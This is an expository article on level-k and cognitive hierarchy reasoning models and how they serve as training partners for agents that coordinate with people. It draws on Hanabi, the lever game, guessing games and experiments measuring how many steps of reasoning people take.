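# Level-k and cognitive hierarchy partners for training agents that coordinate with people

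## Why agents trained with themselves fail with strangers

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models come from behavioural game theory, the branch of economics that studies how people play games in practice. Both describe a person as reasoning a few steps about what others will do. A player at the bottom acts without modelling anyone, a player one step up chooses the best reply to that behaviour, and so on. Machine learning researchers use the same construction to make artificial teammates. They start with a player that follows a very simple strategy, train a second to do as well as possible with the first, then train a third to do as well as possible with the second. They use the resulting players as partners for other agents or for people.

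An agent that learns to cooperate by practising with itself can be close to perfect with its own copy and nearly useless with anyone else. Training with level-k and cognitive hierarchy partners is meant to address this failure.

### One score, hidden information

This section considers common-payoff games in which each player sees only part of the situation. All players receive the same reward, so they differ only in what they know and what they expect of each other. A policy is a rule that takes everything a player has seen and done so far and returns a probability for each available action. J(π, ρ) is the average score when the first player uses policy π and the second uses policy ρ. A best response to ρ is a policy π that makes J(π, ρ) as large as possible. Because this definition depends on ρ, a best response to one partner may score poorly with another.

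In self-play, one training process controls both players and adjusts their policies to raise their joint score. If the process settles, each policy is a best response to the other. That is a strong result for chess or two-player poker. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that the stable solutions of a two-player game are interchangeable when one player's gain is the other's loss. A player can follow its half of one solution against an opponent who follows half of another, and lose nothing by it. In cooperative games, players can lose by mixing solutions in this way.

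*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers without talking. They earn the lever's value if they pick the same one and nothing otherwise. Nine levers pay 1 point and one pays 0.9. A pair trained by self-play soon settles on one of the 1-point levers, but which one can differ between training runs. If two pairs from separate runs swap partners, the chance that the new partners' levers match is one in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. Two strangers who both thought about the problem would do much better by choosing the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that stands out. Self-play pairs never learn to pick it, because partners who train together can earn more by settling on a 1-point lever.

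The swap has a name, cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the current form of the definition. For two separately trained pairs (π₁, π₂) and (ρ₁, ρ₂), the cross-play score is the average over both ways of mixing them:

XP = ½ [ J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂) ]

The self-play score, J(π₁, π₂), is what the original pair earns together. A large gap between the average self-play score and the average cross-play score means that the agents depend on conventions they settled privately during training. Zero-shot coordination aims to close that gap by designing a training method that lets independently trained agents cooperate well at their first meeting, when their designers have agreed only on the method.

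### The rules of Hanabi

The usual test for this is Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so you see your partner's hand but not your own.

On a turn a player does one of three things.

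- **Hint.** Name a colour or a rank and point out every card in the partner's hand that matches it. The partner must hold at least one such card. A hint costs one of eight shared information tokens.
- **Discard.** Throw a card away and draw another, which returns a token to the team.
- **Play.** Put a card on the table. If it is the next card of its colour, it joins the stack. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

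Completing a stack also returns a token. When the deck runs out, each player takes one last turn. Every card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum is 25. If the team loses its third life, it scores zero. Some studies let the team keep its points instead, which makes their scores much higher than they would be under the published rule.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to state the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good teams therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

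Grounded information is what an action reveals through the rules alone, without any agreed code. Suppose that at the start of a game of Hanabi, your partner hints "red" and points to one of your five cards, and you can see no red card in your partner's hand. You now know from the rules that this card is red and that your other four are not. Only red 1s are playable at this point, and they make up three of the ten red cards, so your card has a 30 per cent chance of being playable and it would be reckless to play it on grounded information alone.

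### How a private code arises

If your partner instead holds a red 4 in the first position and a blue 1 in the second, again with all five stacks empty, you could point to the playable blue 1 by hinting "blue" or "1". But suppose that early in self-play, the agent in the other seat happened to be slightly more likely to play its second card after a red hint than after any other. Red hints given when the second card was playable would then have scored slightly better than chance, and training would have made them more frequent. That would have made playing the second card after a red hint more rewarding too. After enough games, the pair has a rule that a red hint means "play your second card". The pair scores the point even though the hint identifies only the first card as red and reveals nothing about the second except that it is not red.

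A newcomer who receives the same hint reasonably assumes that the card must be useful now, because their partner used a scarce token to single it out. The newcomer plays the red 4, and the team loses a life.

Such a rule is a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate that succeeds only if both partners follow it. Nothing singles out this particular one. If an agent gives each of the five colours a different card position to stand for, it can do so in 120 ways, all equally good in self-play. Two training runs that each landed on one of the 120 at random would agree completely once in 120 times, and on average would agree about a single colour. (Codes that agents learn are messier than this, partly because a player can hint only the colours that the partner holds.)

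Real agents behave much like the example. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents by one self-play method, using four network designs and three random starting points for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Among the agents they examined most closely, one used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card". Bard and colleagues had found the same problem a year earlier. Their agents scored 20 or more with themselves, but some scored essentially zero with every other agent. One of those agents used colour hints to mark the partner's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used the colour of the hint to tell the partner which card to play.

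Self-play rewarded these agents for scoring well with each other, and they learned to do so. Their failure with strangers therefore doesn't mean they are bad at Hanabi.

### Standing in for the stranger

There is some evidence that cross-play between training runs predicts how well an agent will do with a stranger that uses the same method. A full test would have several teams program the method from its description, but almost nobody does this. Wolski and colleagues imitated it by varying the programming details of one method, Other-Play, in one game, a Hanabi alternative called Yokai. Agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, with overlapping error margins. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result carries over to other games or methods.

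In a harder test, Hu and colleagues paired agents with people. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who were familiar with Hanabi but not experts. Each person played one game with a self-play agent and one with an agent trained by Other-Play, the researchers' method for preventing private codes. Other-Play randomly relabels the colours for each player during training, so codes that depend on specific colours stop working. With the self-play agent, people averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85 per cent of games. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45 per cent. These averages include points from games in which teams lost all their lives. The published rule scores such games as zero, so the self-play teams could have averaged at most 3.75 under it, because only three of their 20 games would have counted.

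The self-play agent in that experiment did well in cross-play, averaging 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but people still could not play with it. Researchers should therefore require a good cross-play score before testing an agent with people, but the score is a poor substitute for that test.

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so most researchers use a substitute, such as a human proxy, which is a policy trained on records of human play. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) built a proxy called Clone Bot from 208,974 games played on Board Game Arena. They used behavioural cloning, training a network to predict the move the human made in each recorded situation. Other proxies are trained on games from hanab.live, where a community of enthusiasts plays.

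A human proxy inherits only some of the habits of the people whose records it was trained on. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, found that clones of hanab.live players kept the conventions that people share with artificial agents but lost the ones peculiar to people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether rankings from synthetic partners hold up with people, and announces a study with 100 participants to test this in a different kind of game. Until more such results exist, an agent's score with a human proxy is decent evidence of how well it coordinates with that proxy, but weaker evidence of how well it would coordinate with people.

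Language models also have this problem, although their training data presumably includes text about Hanabi. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game with three colours, three ranks and one life. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out a playable red 1, but the hint also touched a useless duplicate of a yellow 1 already on the table. GPT 5.2 assumed, as many human players do, that nobody hints a card that will never be played, so it played the duplicate and lost the team's only life. The loss in score may be smaller than with self-play agents, though. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that teams mixing a stronger and a weaker language model score between what each model scores with itself.

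### Signals that a stranger could reconstruct

An agent that avoids all conventions and relies only on grounded information would not play as people do. Fukushima and Puphal used a measure introduced in *The Convention Gap* (2026), which compares how likely each played card was to fail, given only what the rules guaranteed, with how often such plays did fail. In games from hanab.live, people sometimes played a card that no hint had touched, right after their partner had hinted the colour of a different card. Based on grounded information, 69.6 per cent of those plays should have failed, but only 5.7 per cent did. The pattern matches the "finesse", a convention that the hanab.live community writes down and teaches, so the result describes trained enthusiasts better than casual players.

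But even beginners infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. Bard and colleagues observe that people with no experience of Hanabi will, in their first game, point out playable cards and confidently play cards they can only partly identify. Without any prior agreement, they ask why a partner would mention this card, and the answer is usually that it can be played. A newcomer can work out that a hinted card is probably playable by thinking about what the partner wants, but can't work out an arbitrary convention such as "red means play your second card" by reasoning alone.

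Partners built by reasoning depth try to exploit this difference. Cui and colleagues begin with a player that picks uniformly at random among the legal moves. Its random hints convey only grounded information, so a player trained to respond to it has no private code to learn. That second player learns to play cards when their literal description makes the play likely to succeed. A third player, trained to respond to the second, has reason to give hints that complete such descriptions, so it starts to give hints about useful cards. A fourth can then take a hint as a sign that the card is useful and play it sooner. Trained agents follow this sequence only loosely. Each new meaning comes from the behaviour one step below, so in principle the whole sequence depends only on the starting player, and two designers who agree on that player should arrive at compatible players without exchanging anything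 else.

Separate runs of level-k training can still produce agents that fail to coordinate, because whenever two responses are equally good, training has to choose one and may choose differently each time. In the lever game, against a partner who pulls at random, each of the nine 1-point levers is worth 0.1 and the odd one 0.09. The first responder therefore picks arbitrarily among the nine, the next responder copies it, and two separate runs are back to matching one time in nine. Hu and colleagues concluded that reasoning hierarchies must fail in that game. The method has more to work with in Hanabi, where hints have a literal meaning that levers lack.

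One question is how to build these partners in a full-size game without reintroducing private codes. The other is what happens when the partners' depth (the number of best-response steps they take above the bottom level) differs from that of the people an agent eventually meets. Results with artificial agents already give some cause for concern. Fukushima and Puphal tested agents from off-belief learning, a related method in which each level interprets past moves as if the level below had made them. A level-5 agent averaged 24.16 points with its own copy, and a level-1 agent averaged 21.09 with its own. Together they averaged 19.33, so the level-1 agent did better with its own copy than with the stronger agent.

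## Two models of limited reasoning depth

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models both define players level by level, starting from the lowest. A level-k player expects a partner exactly one level below it, while a cognitive hierarchy player expects a mixture of all lower levels. The two kinds of player behave alike at level 1 and can diverge from level 2 onwards.

### The recursion

Both models start from level 0, a policy π₀ that does not model the partner. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) let π₀ pick actions uniformly at random and call this a placeholder. Designers of artificial partners have to choose π₀ more carefully.

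In the level-k model, each higher level is a best response to the level immediately below it:

πₖ maximises J(π, πₖ₋₁) over all policies π, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

A player only assumes its partner's level. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, a 2011 application of level-k reasoning, points out that a level-2 player treats the other player as level 1 whether or not that is true.

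The cognitive hierarchy model also needs f(h), the share of players at each level h. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the levels below its own and believes that nobody else exists. The shares below level k add up to less than one, so the player scales them up until they do. Its belief that a partner is at level h is therefore

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [ f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1) ] for h < k, and 0 for h ≥ k.

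The player then best-responds to that mixture:

πₖ maximises gₖ(0) J(π, π₀) + gₖ(1) J(π, π₁) + … + gₖ(k−1) J(π, πₖ₋₁).

Camerer and colleagues take the share of players at each level k from a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!, where τ is the average number of reasoning steps in the population. The ratio of each level's share to the one below, f(k)/f(k−1) = τ/k, falls as k rises. They justify this by the limits of working memory, since a level-k player has to do all the calculations of the levels below as well as its own. They suggest τ = 1.5 as a reasonable guess for a new game, which puts 22.3 per cent of players at level 0, 33.5 per cent at level 1, 25.1 per cent at level 2, 12.6 per cent at level 3 and 6.6 per cent higher up.

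A level-2 player in this population assumes that its partner is level 0 or level 1. The shares of these levels, 0.223 and 0.335, add up to 0.558, and dividing each share by this total gives probabilities of 0.4 for level 0 and 0.6 for level 1. A level-3 player gives levels 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of about 0.28, 0.41 and 0.31.

Level-k is the special case in which gₖ(k−1) = 1. The cognitive hierarchy model approximates level-k when τ is much larger than k, because nearly everyone below level k is then at level k−1.

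At τ = 1.5, a level-1 player in the cognitive hierarchy overlooks 78 per cent of the population and a level-4 player only 7 per cent, so deeper players have more accurate beliefs. In the level-k model, beliefs become less accurate above level 2. In the same population, a level-2 player is right about its partner's level for a third of people, and a level-4 player for one in eight. Camerer and colleagues prefer their own model partly for this reason, though they concede that the level-k model fits experimental data about as well.

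Neither model lets a player believe that its partner reasons as deeply as it does. Camerer and colleagues defend this strong assumption with evidence that people overrate their relative skill. The assumption also simplifies computation. If players expected some partners to reason at their own level, their policy would have to be a best response partly to itself. Instead, each level is an ordinary single-player problem with a known partner, so machine learning researchers can use a standard algorithm.

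### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The standard illustration is a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Suppose that level-0 players average 50 and that the group is large enough for one guess to make no difference to the average. With τ = 1.5, the two models give these guesses:

| Level | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
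|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.5% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

Level-k guesses fall by a third at each level and approach zero. A cognitive hierarchy player at level 2 expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and so guesses 26.7. At higher levels, cognitive hierarchy guesses level off at about 22.3, because even the deepest player knows that the group includes players at levels 0 and 1, who raise the average. A level-k player at level 2 guesses 22.2, which is lower than the guess of any player in this cognitive hierarchy.

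Researchers can infer little about a player's reasoning depth from a single guess until they specify both the model and level 0. A guess of 33.3 is one step above a level 0 that averages 50, but two steps above a level 0 that averages 75. Real groups usually average between 20 and 35 the first time they play, and converting those averages into steps requires the same assumptions.

When the game has only two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so zero is the safest choice against anyone. Camerer and colleagues note that everyone from level 1 up should therefore pick zero. A researcher could not tell a level-1 player from a level-10 player in this version of the game.

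### Mistaken beliefs and noisy choices

In an equilibrium, players best-respond to their beliefs about each other, and those beliefs are correct. The only equilibrium in the guessing game is for everyone to guess zero. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy players also best-respond to their beliefs, but their beliefs are usually wrong.

Quantal response equilibrium makes the opposite compromise. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, describe players whose beliefs about each other are accurate but whose choices are noisy. In the usual logit form, a player who expects a payoff of Uⱼ from option j chooses it with probability

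pⱼ = e^(λUⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(λUᵢ).

When λ is zero the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player comes closer to an exact best response. Because everyone anticipates everyone else's noise, finding the solution means solving for all players at once, with no bottom level to start from.

The models' predictions can differ widely, as they do in one game that Rogers and colleagues tested. Two players each choose A, B or C. Against a random partner, B earns 56.3 on average, C earns 49 and A earns 40.3, so level 1 chooses B. The best reply to B is A, and the best reply to A is B, so successive levels alternate between B and A and never choose C. In the cognitive hierarchy at τ = 1.5, no level above 0 chooses C either. But C is the best reply to C, so both players choosing it is an equilibrium. Participants chose C 63 per cent of the time, and quantal response predicted 64 per cent. The cognitive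 hierarchy fit best at τ = 0, where everyone chooses at random.

The cognitive hierarchy predicted play better than quantal response in another of their games, a version of matching pennies in which one option for each player appeared twice. A logit player gives each copy its own share of the probability, which inflates the total for the duplicated option. Row players chose the option without a copy 78 per cent of the time. The cognitive hierarchy predicted 73 per cent and quantal response 51 per cent.

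Researchers can combine noise with levels. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) models the other drivers a self-driving car encounters with levels that follow the logit rule, so a simulated driver usually but not always takes the better action. Rogers and colleagues connect the models formally by letting the precision λ rise in equal increments with the level and having each player believe that all others are at lower levels. As the increments grow, the predictions approach those of the cognitive hierarchy in almost all finite games.

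### Level numbers in other literatures

Related fields also number levels of reasoning, but usually from a different starting point. Psychologists use orders of theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what others know, believe or want. *Logic in the Lab* (2013) defines zero-order reasoning as reasoning about facts of the world, and each higher order as reasoning about reasoning of the order below. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a zero-order agent treats its partner as part of the environment, and an agent of order k assumes its partner has order k−1.

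Theory-of-mind orders resemble the levels in level-k, but they start from a different kind of player. A zero-order agent already pursues a goal and merely ignores that its partner has one, which describes level 1 in the level-k model. *Theory of mind in the Mod game* therefore equates one step of iterated reasoning, approximately, with zero-order theory of mind. An average of 1.5 steps falls between zero-order and first-order theory of mind, so reading 1.5 as an order overstates people's reasoning depth by one step.

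*EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must act on what others know, counts depth in yet another way. At depth 1 an agent has to learn a fact, which *EnactToM* calls zeroth-order, and at depth 2 it has to reason about what another agent knows. These numbers happen to match those of level-k, but they describe how demanding a task is, not how a player thinks.

Planning research has its own version, the interactive POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard model of a single agent that plans without seeing the whole situation. In an interactive POMDP, the planner is also uncertain about how the other agent thinks. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines this uncertainty by level. At level 0, the planner is uncertain only about the physical state S. At a higher level l, it is uncertain about S × Mₗ₋₁, the physical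 state together with a model of the other agent from a set that goes up to level l−1.

According to *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011), a level-0 planner in this scheme solves an ordinary POMDP and treats the other agent's actions as noise, which again makes it level 1 in the economists' numbering. The "subintentional" models below it, such as simple controllers that follow a rule without any goal, correspond to the economists' level 0.

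| Level-k or cognitive hierarchy | Theory of mind | Interactive POMDP | Task depth in *EnactToM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | none | subintentional model | none |
| Level 1 | zero-order | level 0 | 1 |
| Level 2 | first-order | level 1 | 2 |
| Level 3 | second-order | level 2 | 3 |

The correspondence is rough. An interactive POMDP's level is the maximum depth of reasoning, so a planner at level 2 may be certain that it faces a controller that does no reasoning. Like a cognitive hierarchy player, the planner holds beliefs over all the models below its level, but it also revises them as it observes the other agent, whereas the Poisson weights describe only a player's prior beliefs. This flexibility requires a lot of computation, since a planner that considers M models at every level must solve on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs to solve level l.

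### The ladder property

In cooperative games, level-k has one attractive guarantee. Take a common-payoff game that is symmetric, meaning that the score stays the same when the players swap seats: J(π, ρ) = J(ρ, π). If the seats differ, as when one player moves first, averaging over both seatings restores the symmetry. Suppose also that every level is an exact best response to the one below. Then:

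1. Level k+1 is a best response to level k, so J(πₖ₊₁, πₖ) ≥ J(π, πₖ) for every policy π.
2. Level k−1 is one of those policies, so J(πₖ₊₁, πₖ) ≥ J(πₖ₋₁, πₖ).
3. By symmetry, J(πₖ₋₁, πₖ) = J(πₖ, πₖ₋₁).

It follows that

J(πₖ₊₁, πₖ) ≥ J(πₖ, πₖ₋₁).

Level k+1 scores at least as much with level k as level k scored with level k−1, because level k+1 could always match that score by copying level k−1.

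If the two scores are equal, level k−1 is also a best response to level k, and the two policies form an equilibrium. In a finite game with a fixed rule for breaking ties, the score can rise only finitely many times, so the process must end at an equilibrium, though possibly a poor one. Real training finds only approximate best responses, so the score can fall, but if level k+1 is within ε of the best response, the score drops by at most ε at that step.

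The property covers only neighbouring levels of one hierarchy. For example, two people who meet in a corridor score 1 if one goes north and the other south, and 0 if they block each other. If level 0 goes north 60 per cent of the time, level 1 goes south, level 2 north, level 3 south, and so on. Level 1 scores 0.6 on average with level 0, and each higher level scores 1 with the level below it, as the property requires. But two level-2 players score 0 because both go north, and a level-1 and a level-3 player score 0 because both go south.

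Camerer and colleagues found the same alternation in a game where firms decide whether to enter a market with limited room, and they counted it against the level-k rule. Under that rule, odd levels enter exactly when even levels above 0 stay out.

The guarantee does not carry over to the cognitive hierarchy. In the corridor with τ = 1.5, level 1 goes south and level 2 goes north, so they pass each other. Level 3 expects the mixture of levels below it to go south 52 per cent of the time, so going north is its best response, though only slightly better than going south. It then collides with level 2, and the score between neighbouring levels falls from 1 to 0.

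In Hanabi, Cui and colleagues trained five levels one after another and measured how well each played with the level below. The average scores for levels 1 through 5 were 0.03, 6.66, 17.99, 21.41 and 22.77. When they paired level 5 with level-4 agents from other training runs, the average fell to 17.04. The ladder property predicts the increase across levels but not this drop, because an agent from another run is a different policy even if it has the same level number.

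### Ten levers

The lever game has nine levers worth 1 point each and one worth 0.9. If level 0 pulls a lever uniformly at random, how both models do in this game follows from their definitions alone.

Level 1 rules out the odd lever and is indifferent among the other nine, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties. Camerer and colleagues have players choose with equal probability among tied options, so level 1 picks each of the nine with probability 1/9. For a level-k player at level 2, each of the nine is then worth 1/9 and the odd lever is worth nothing. A cognitive hierarchy player at level 2 also allows for level-0 partners, who choose at random, so it gives the odd lever a small value, but still less than any of the others. The same ranking holds at every higher level. In both models, all levels above 0 therefore pick at random among the nine, and two such players match with probability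 1/9.

A trained agent is more likely to settle on a single lever, which every later level then copies. For the cognitive hierarchy, this follows from a result by Camerer and colleagues, who prove that once some level plays its part of an equilibrium in which everyone makes the same fixed choice, all higher levels do too. That choice was already best against the mixture of lower levels, and it is also best against the level just added. Within the run, the score between neighbouring levels rises from 0.1 to 1 and stays there, so the ladder property holds even though separate runs still match only one time in nine.

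Adding noise doesn't help players in the hierarchy coordinate. A logit player at level 1 pulls the odd lever slightly less often than any particular 1-point lever, which makes the odd lever even less attractive to level 2. Cross-play scores stay between 0.099, the score of two players who pull completely at random, and 0.111.

Cui and colleagues expect a shared level 0 to be enough for coordination because, in principle, it determines the hierarchy's final policy. It no longer does when ties are broken arbitrarily. Splitting ties equally gives two designers exactly the same policy, "pick one of the nine at random", but their agents match no more often than with arbitrary tie-breaking, because each agent still chooses its lever by chance.

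The same reasoning applies to any game with interchangeable options. Hu and colleagues define a symmetry as a relabelling of the situations, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. If level 0 treats the swapped options alike, they are worth the same to level 1. If level 1 then splits its ties equally, it also treats them alike, and so does every higher level.

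A small bias in level 0 can supply such a reason. Suppose level 0 pulled the odd lever 11 per cent of the time instead of 10, and spread the rest evenly over the others. The odd lever would be worth 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.099 to level 1, and each of the others 0.0989. Level 1 would choose the odd lever, every higher level would follow, and agents from independent runs would score 0.9 when paired. If level 0 favoured the leftmost lever instead, they would score a full point, provided that both designers meant the same lever by "leftmost". Hu and colleagues exclude such shared labels from their setting.

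The rules of the game can also distinguish the options, which is why both models make a firm prediction in the stag hunt. Each player chooses between a safe option that pays x, between 0 and 1, and a risky one that pays 1 if everybody chooses it and 0 otherwise. With two players and a random level 0, the risky option is worth ½ to level 1, which takes it if x is below ½. All higher levels do the same. With three players, both of the others choose the risky option only a quarter of the time, so the threshold drops to ¼. The predicted outcome is not always the best one available. At x = 0.6, two players of any level above 0 choose the safe option and get 0.6 each, although they would get 1 each if both chose the risky one.

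Other-Play, the relabelling method of Hu and colleagues, gets around the problem by using the symmetries directly. Its objective is to

maximise the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ,

where π¹ and π² are the two players' policies. The relabelling shuffles the nine 1-point levers, so any of them is worth 1/9 on average. It cannot move the odd lever, which is still worth 0.9, so Other-Play picks that one. The method requires someone to list the game's symmetries first, and in a complicated game finding them is computationally hard. A hierarchy needs only a level 0.

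In Hanabi, higher levels of a hierarchy can build on the literal meaning of hints, but the five colours are interchangeable. If level 0 hints at random, no level has a reason to give red a meaning that blue lacks. A convention that gives colours different meanings can arise only where two responses are tied, or so close that training picks one by accident.

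## How many steps people reason in experiments

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models specify what a player at each level does, but only experiments can establish how many people play at each level. When people first play an unfamiliar game, those whose choices fit the models mostly use one to three steps of reasoning. Many other people's choices fit no level well, and the average number of steps varies with the game, the participants and the researcher's assumptions.

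### First guesses

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the guessing game with 166 people in groups of 15 to 18. The target was one-half, two-thirds or four-thirds of the average guess, depending on the session. Each group played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. The winner of each round received 20 Deutschmarks, about $13 at the time.

Nagel counted steps of reasoning from a level-0 guess of 50. Few people guessed the exact level-k numbers, so she counted guesses within a band around each. When the target was two-thirds, guesses from 30 to 37 counted as one step and guesses from 20 to 25 as two. In the first round, when the target was one-half or two-thirds, almost half of the guesses fell in the bands for one or two steps. No more than 10 per cent were at three or more steps, and nobody guessed zero, the equilibrium.

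Reasoning two steps was also about right for winning. The best guess in the first round was about 25 when the target was two-thirds and 13.5 when it was one-half, both within the two-step band. Anyone who reasoned all the way to zero would have lost to people who stopped much earlier.

Guesses fell quickly over the following rounds. In the two-thirds sessions, the median guess started between 28 and 35 and was 10 or lower by the fourth round. After the first round, players knew the previous round's average, which gave them a better starting point than 50. Measured from that average, two steps remained the most common depth, at 31, 46 and 48 per cent of guesses in rounds two to four. Measuring from 50 instead would make players seem to reason more deeply each round.

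Nagel concluded that people had not learned to reason more deeply. The evidence for this is weaker in the one-half sessions, where the share of guesses at three or more steps rose from 17 per cent in the third round to 44 per cent in the fourth.

### Inferring depth from choices

Nagel's estimates depend on counting steps from 50. When the target is one-half, counting from 100 instead gives the sequence 50, 25, 12.5, so every guess counts as one step deeper. The four-thirds sessions helped her choose between the two starting points. In those sessions, every step from 100 stays at the upper limit of 100, but the median first guess was 66, close to one step up from 50.

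Even with the starting point settled, a guess can fit more than one kind of reasoning. *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) points out that a player in the two-thirds game could begin by ruling out guesses above 66.7, because two-thirds of the average can never be higher than that. If this player then expects the remaining guesses to average 33.3, the best reply is 22.2, which is also the level-2 guess, even though the player never thought about a level-1 player.

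Researchers also need a rule for choices that match no level. They commonly list the types of player they consider plausible, assume that everyone follows one of these types but sometimes makes mistakes, and assign each person the type that makes their choices most likely. The estimated depths of reasoning therefore depend on the list, since a person whose real rule is missing from it is still assigned the closest type.

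Stahl and Wilson's experiments show how much the list of possible types can matter. According to Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Stahl and Wilson classed about half of the participants in a 1994 experiment as level 2. In the experiment reported in *On Players' Models of Other Players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1995), 48 people played twelve games with three actions per player and received no feedback between games. This time the list included a "worldly" type, who best-responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. Costa-Gomes and Crawford report that the new analysis rejected level 2 almost completely in favour of the worldly type, and they suspect that this was a mistake. Georganas and colleagues instead describe the 1995 results as showing that types become steadily rarer as their level rises. Neither account makes the 1995 experiment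 good evidence for a particular share of level-2 players.

### Sixteen games and a record of clicks

Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed an experiment to separate the types more clearly. In the main treatments, 88 people each played 16 guessing games against changing partners, without feedback. Each game had two players, each with their own limits and target, and a player earned more the closer their guess came to their target multiplied by their partner's guess.

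Suppose you must guess between 100 and 500 and aim for 0.7 times your partner's guess, while your partner must guess between 300 and 900 and aims for 1.3 times yours. At level 1 you expect your partner's guess to average 600, so you guess 0.7 × 600 = 420. At level 2 you expect a level-1 partner, who assumes that your guess averages 300 and so guesses 390, and you guess 273. At level 3 you guess 382. The equilibrium guess is 210. A player who first rules out guesses that could never be best for the partner guesses 332.5, so this game distinguishes that kind of reasoning from level 2.

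Each type produces its own sequence of guesses over 16 such games. Of the 88 participants, 43 matched one type's guesses to within half a point in at least seven games. Each game allowed between 200 and 800 different whole-number guesses, so it seems unlikely that they matched by chance. Of these 43 participants, twenty matched level 1, twelve matched level 2, three matched level 3, and eight made equilibrium guesses.

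The researchers had a second source of evidence for most participants. The screen hid the limits and targets in six boxes, and the computer recorded which ones each participant opened. According to an appendix by Costa-Gomes and Crawford, a level-1 player needs only three of the boxes, which hold the partner's two limits and the player's own target. A level-2 player needs all six, because predicting the partner's guess also requires the partner's target and the player's own limits.

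The researchers also checked whether their list of types was complete. They treated the guesses of each of the 88 participants as a separate type and tested whether these new types explained other people's choices better than the original list did. If several people had shared a rule missing from the list, their guesses would have explained each other well. They found no large missing group, but the check cast doubt on many of the original classifications.

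| Type | Matched closely in at least 7 games | Best-fitting type from guesses | Guesses and searches, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20 | 43 | 29 |
| Level 2 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Level 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Other types | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 45 | 0 | 33 |

If every participant is assigned a type, 66 of the 88 are at levels 1 to 3. In the most careful count, only 44 are at those levels, and more than a third of participants are unclassified. Level 1 is about twice as common as level 2 in both counts, so the ratio between those two levels is more certain than the share of people who reason in levels.

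### The 11–20 game

A game with an obvious starting point avoids some of these difficulties. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) let two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Each player receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 shekels if they asked for exactly one shekel less than the other player.

The natural starting point is 20, the largest sure amount. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on. Level 1 also chooses 19 if level 0 picks at random, so the usual argument over what level 0 does hardly matters here. A player doesn't have to be certain of the other's level. Asking for 18 is the best choice for anyone who thinks the other player has more than a 52.5 per cent chance of asking for 19.

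Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. Six per cent asked for 20, 12 per cent for 19, 30 per cent for 18 and 32 per cent for 17. In equilibrium, half of the players would ask for 15 or 16, but only 7 per cent did.

The students also explained their choices afterwards. Almost all of those who asked for 17, 18 or 19 described undercutting step by step, though this was less common among those who asked for 17. Students who asked for less than 17 often said they had guessed. Only one described 16 as four steps of reasoning, and nobody described five or more.

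These explanations make a large difference to the estimated average. If each request's distance from 20 is counted as the number of steps, the students took 2.9 steps on average. Leaving out requests from 11 to 16 as guesses lowers the average to 2.1. The cognitive hierarchy model, which handles the stray choices differently, gives a best-fitting average of 2.36.

Arad and Rubinstein suspected that students might have stopped at three steps because each further step cost them a sure shekel, so they ran a version in which every number from 11 to 19 guaranteed 17 shekels and 20 still guaranteed 20. Depth of reasoning did not increase. Of 53 students, 40 per cent chose 19, 21 per cent chose 18 and 9 per cent chose 17.

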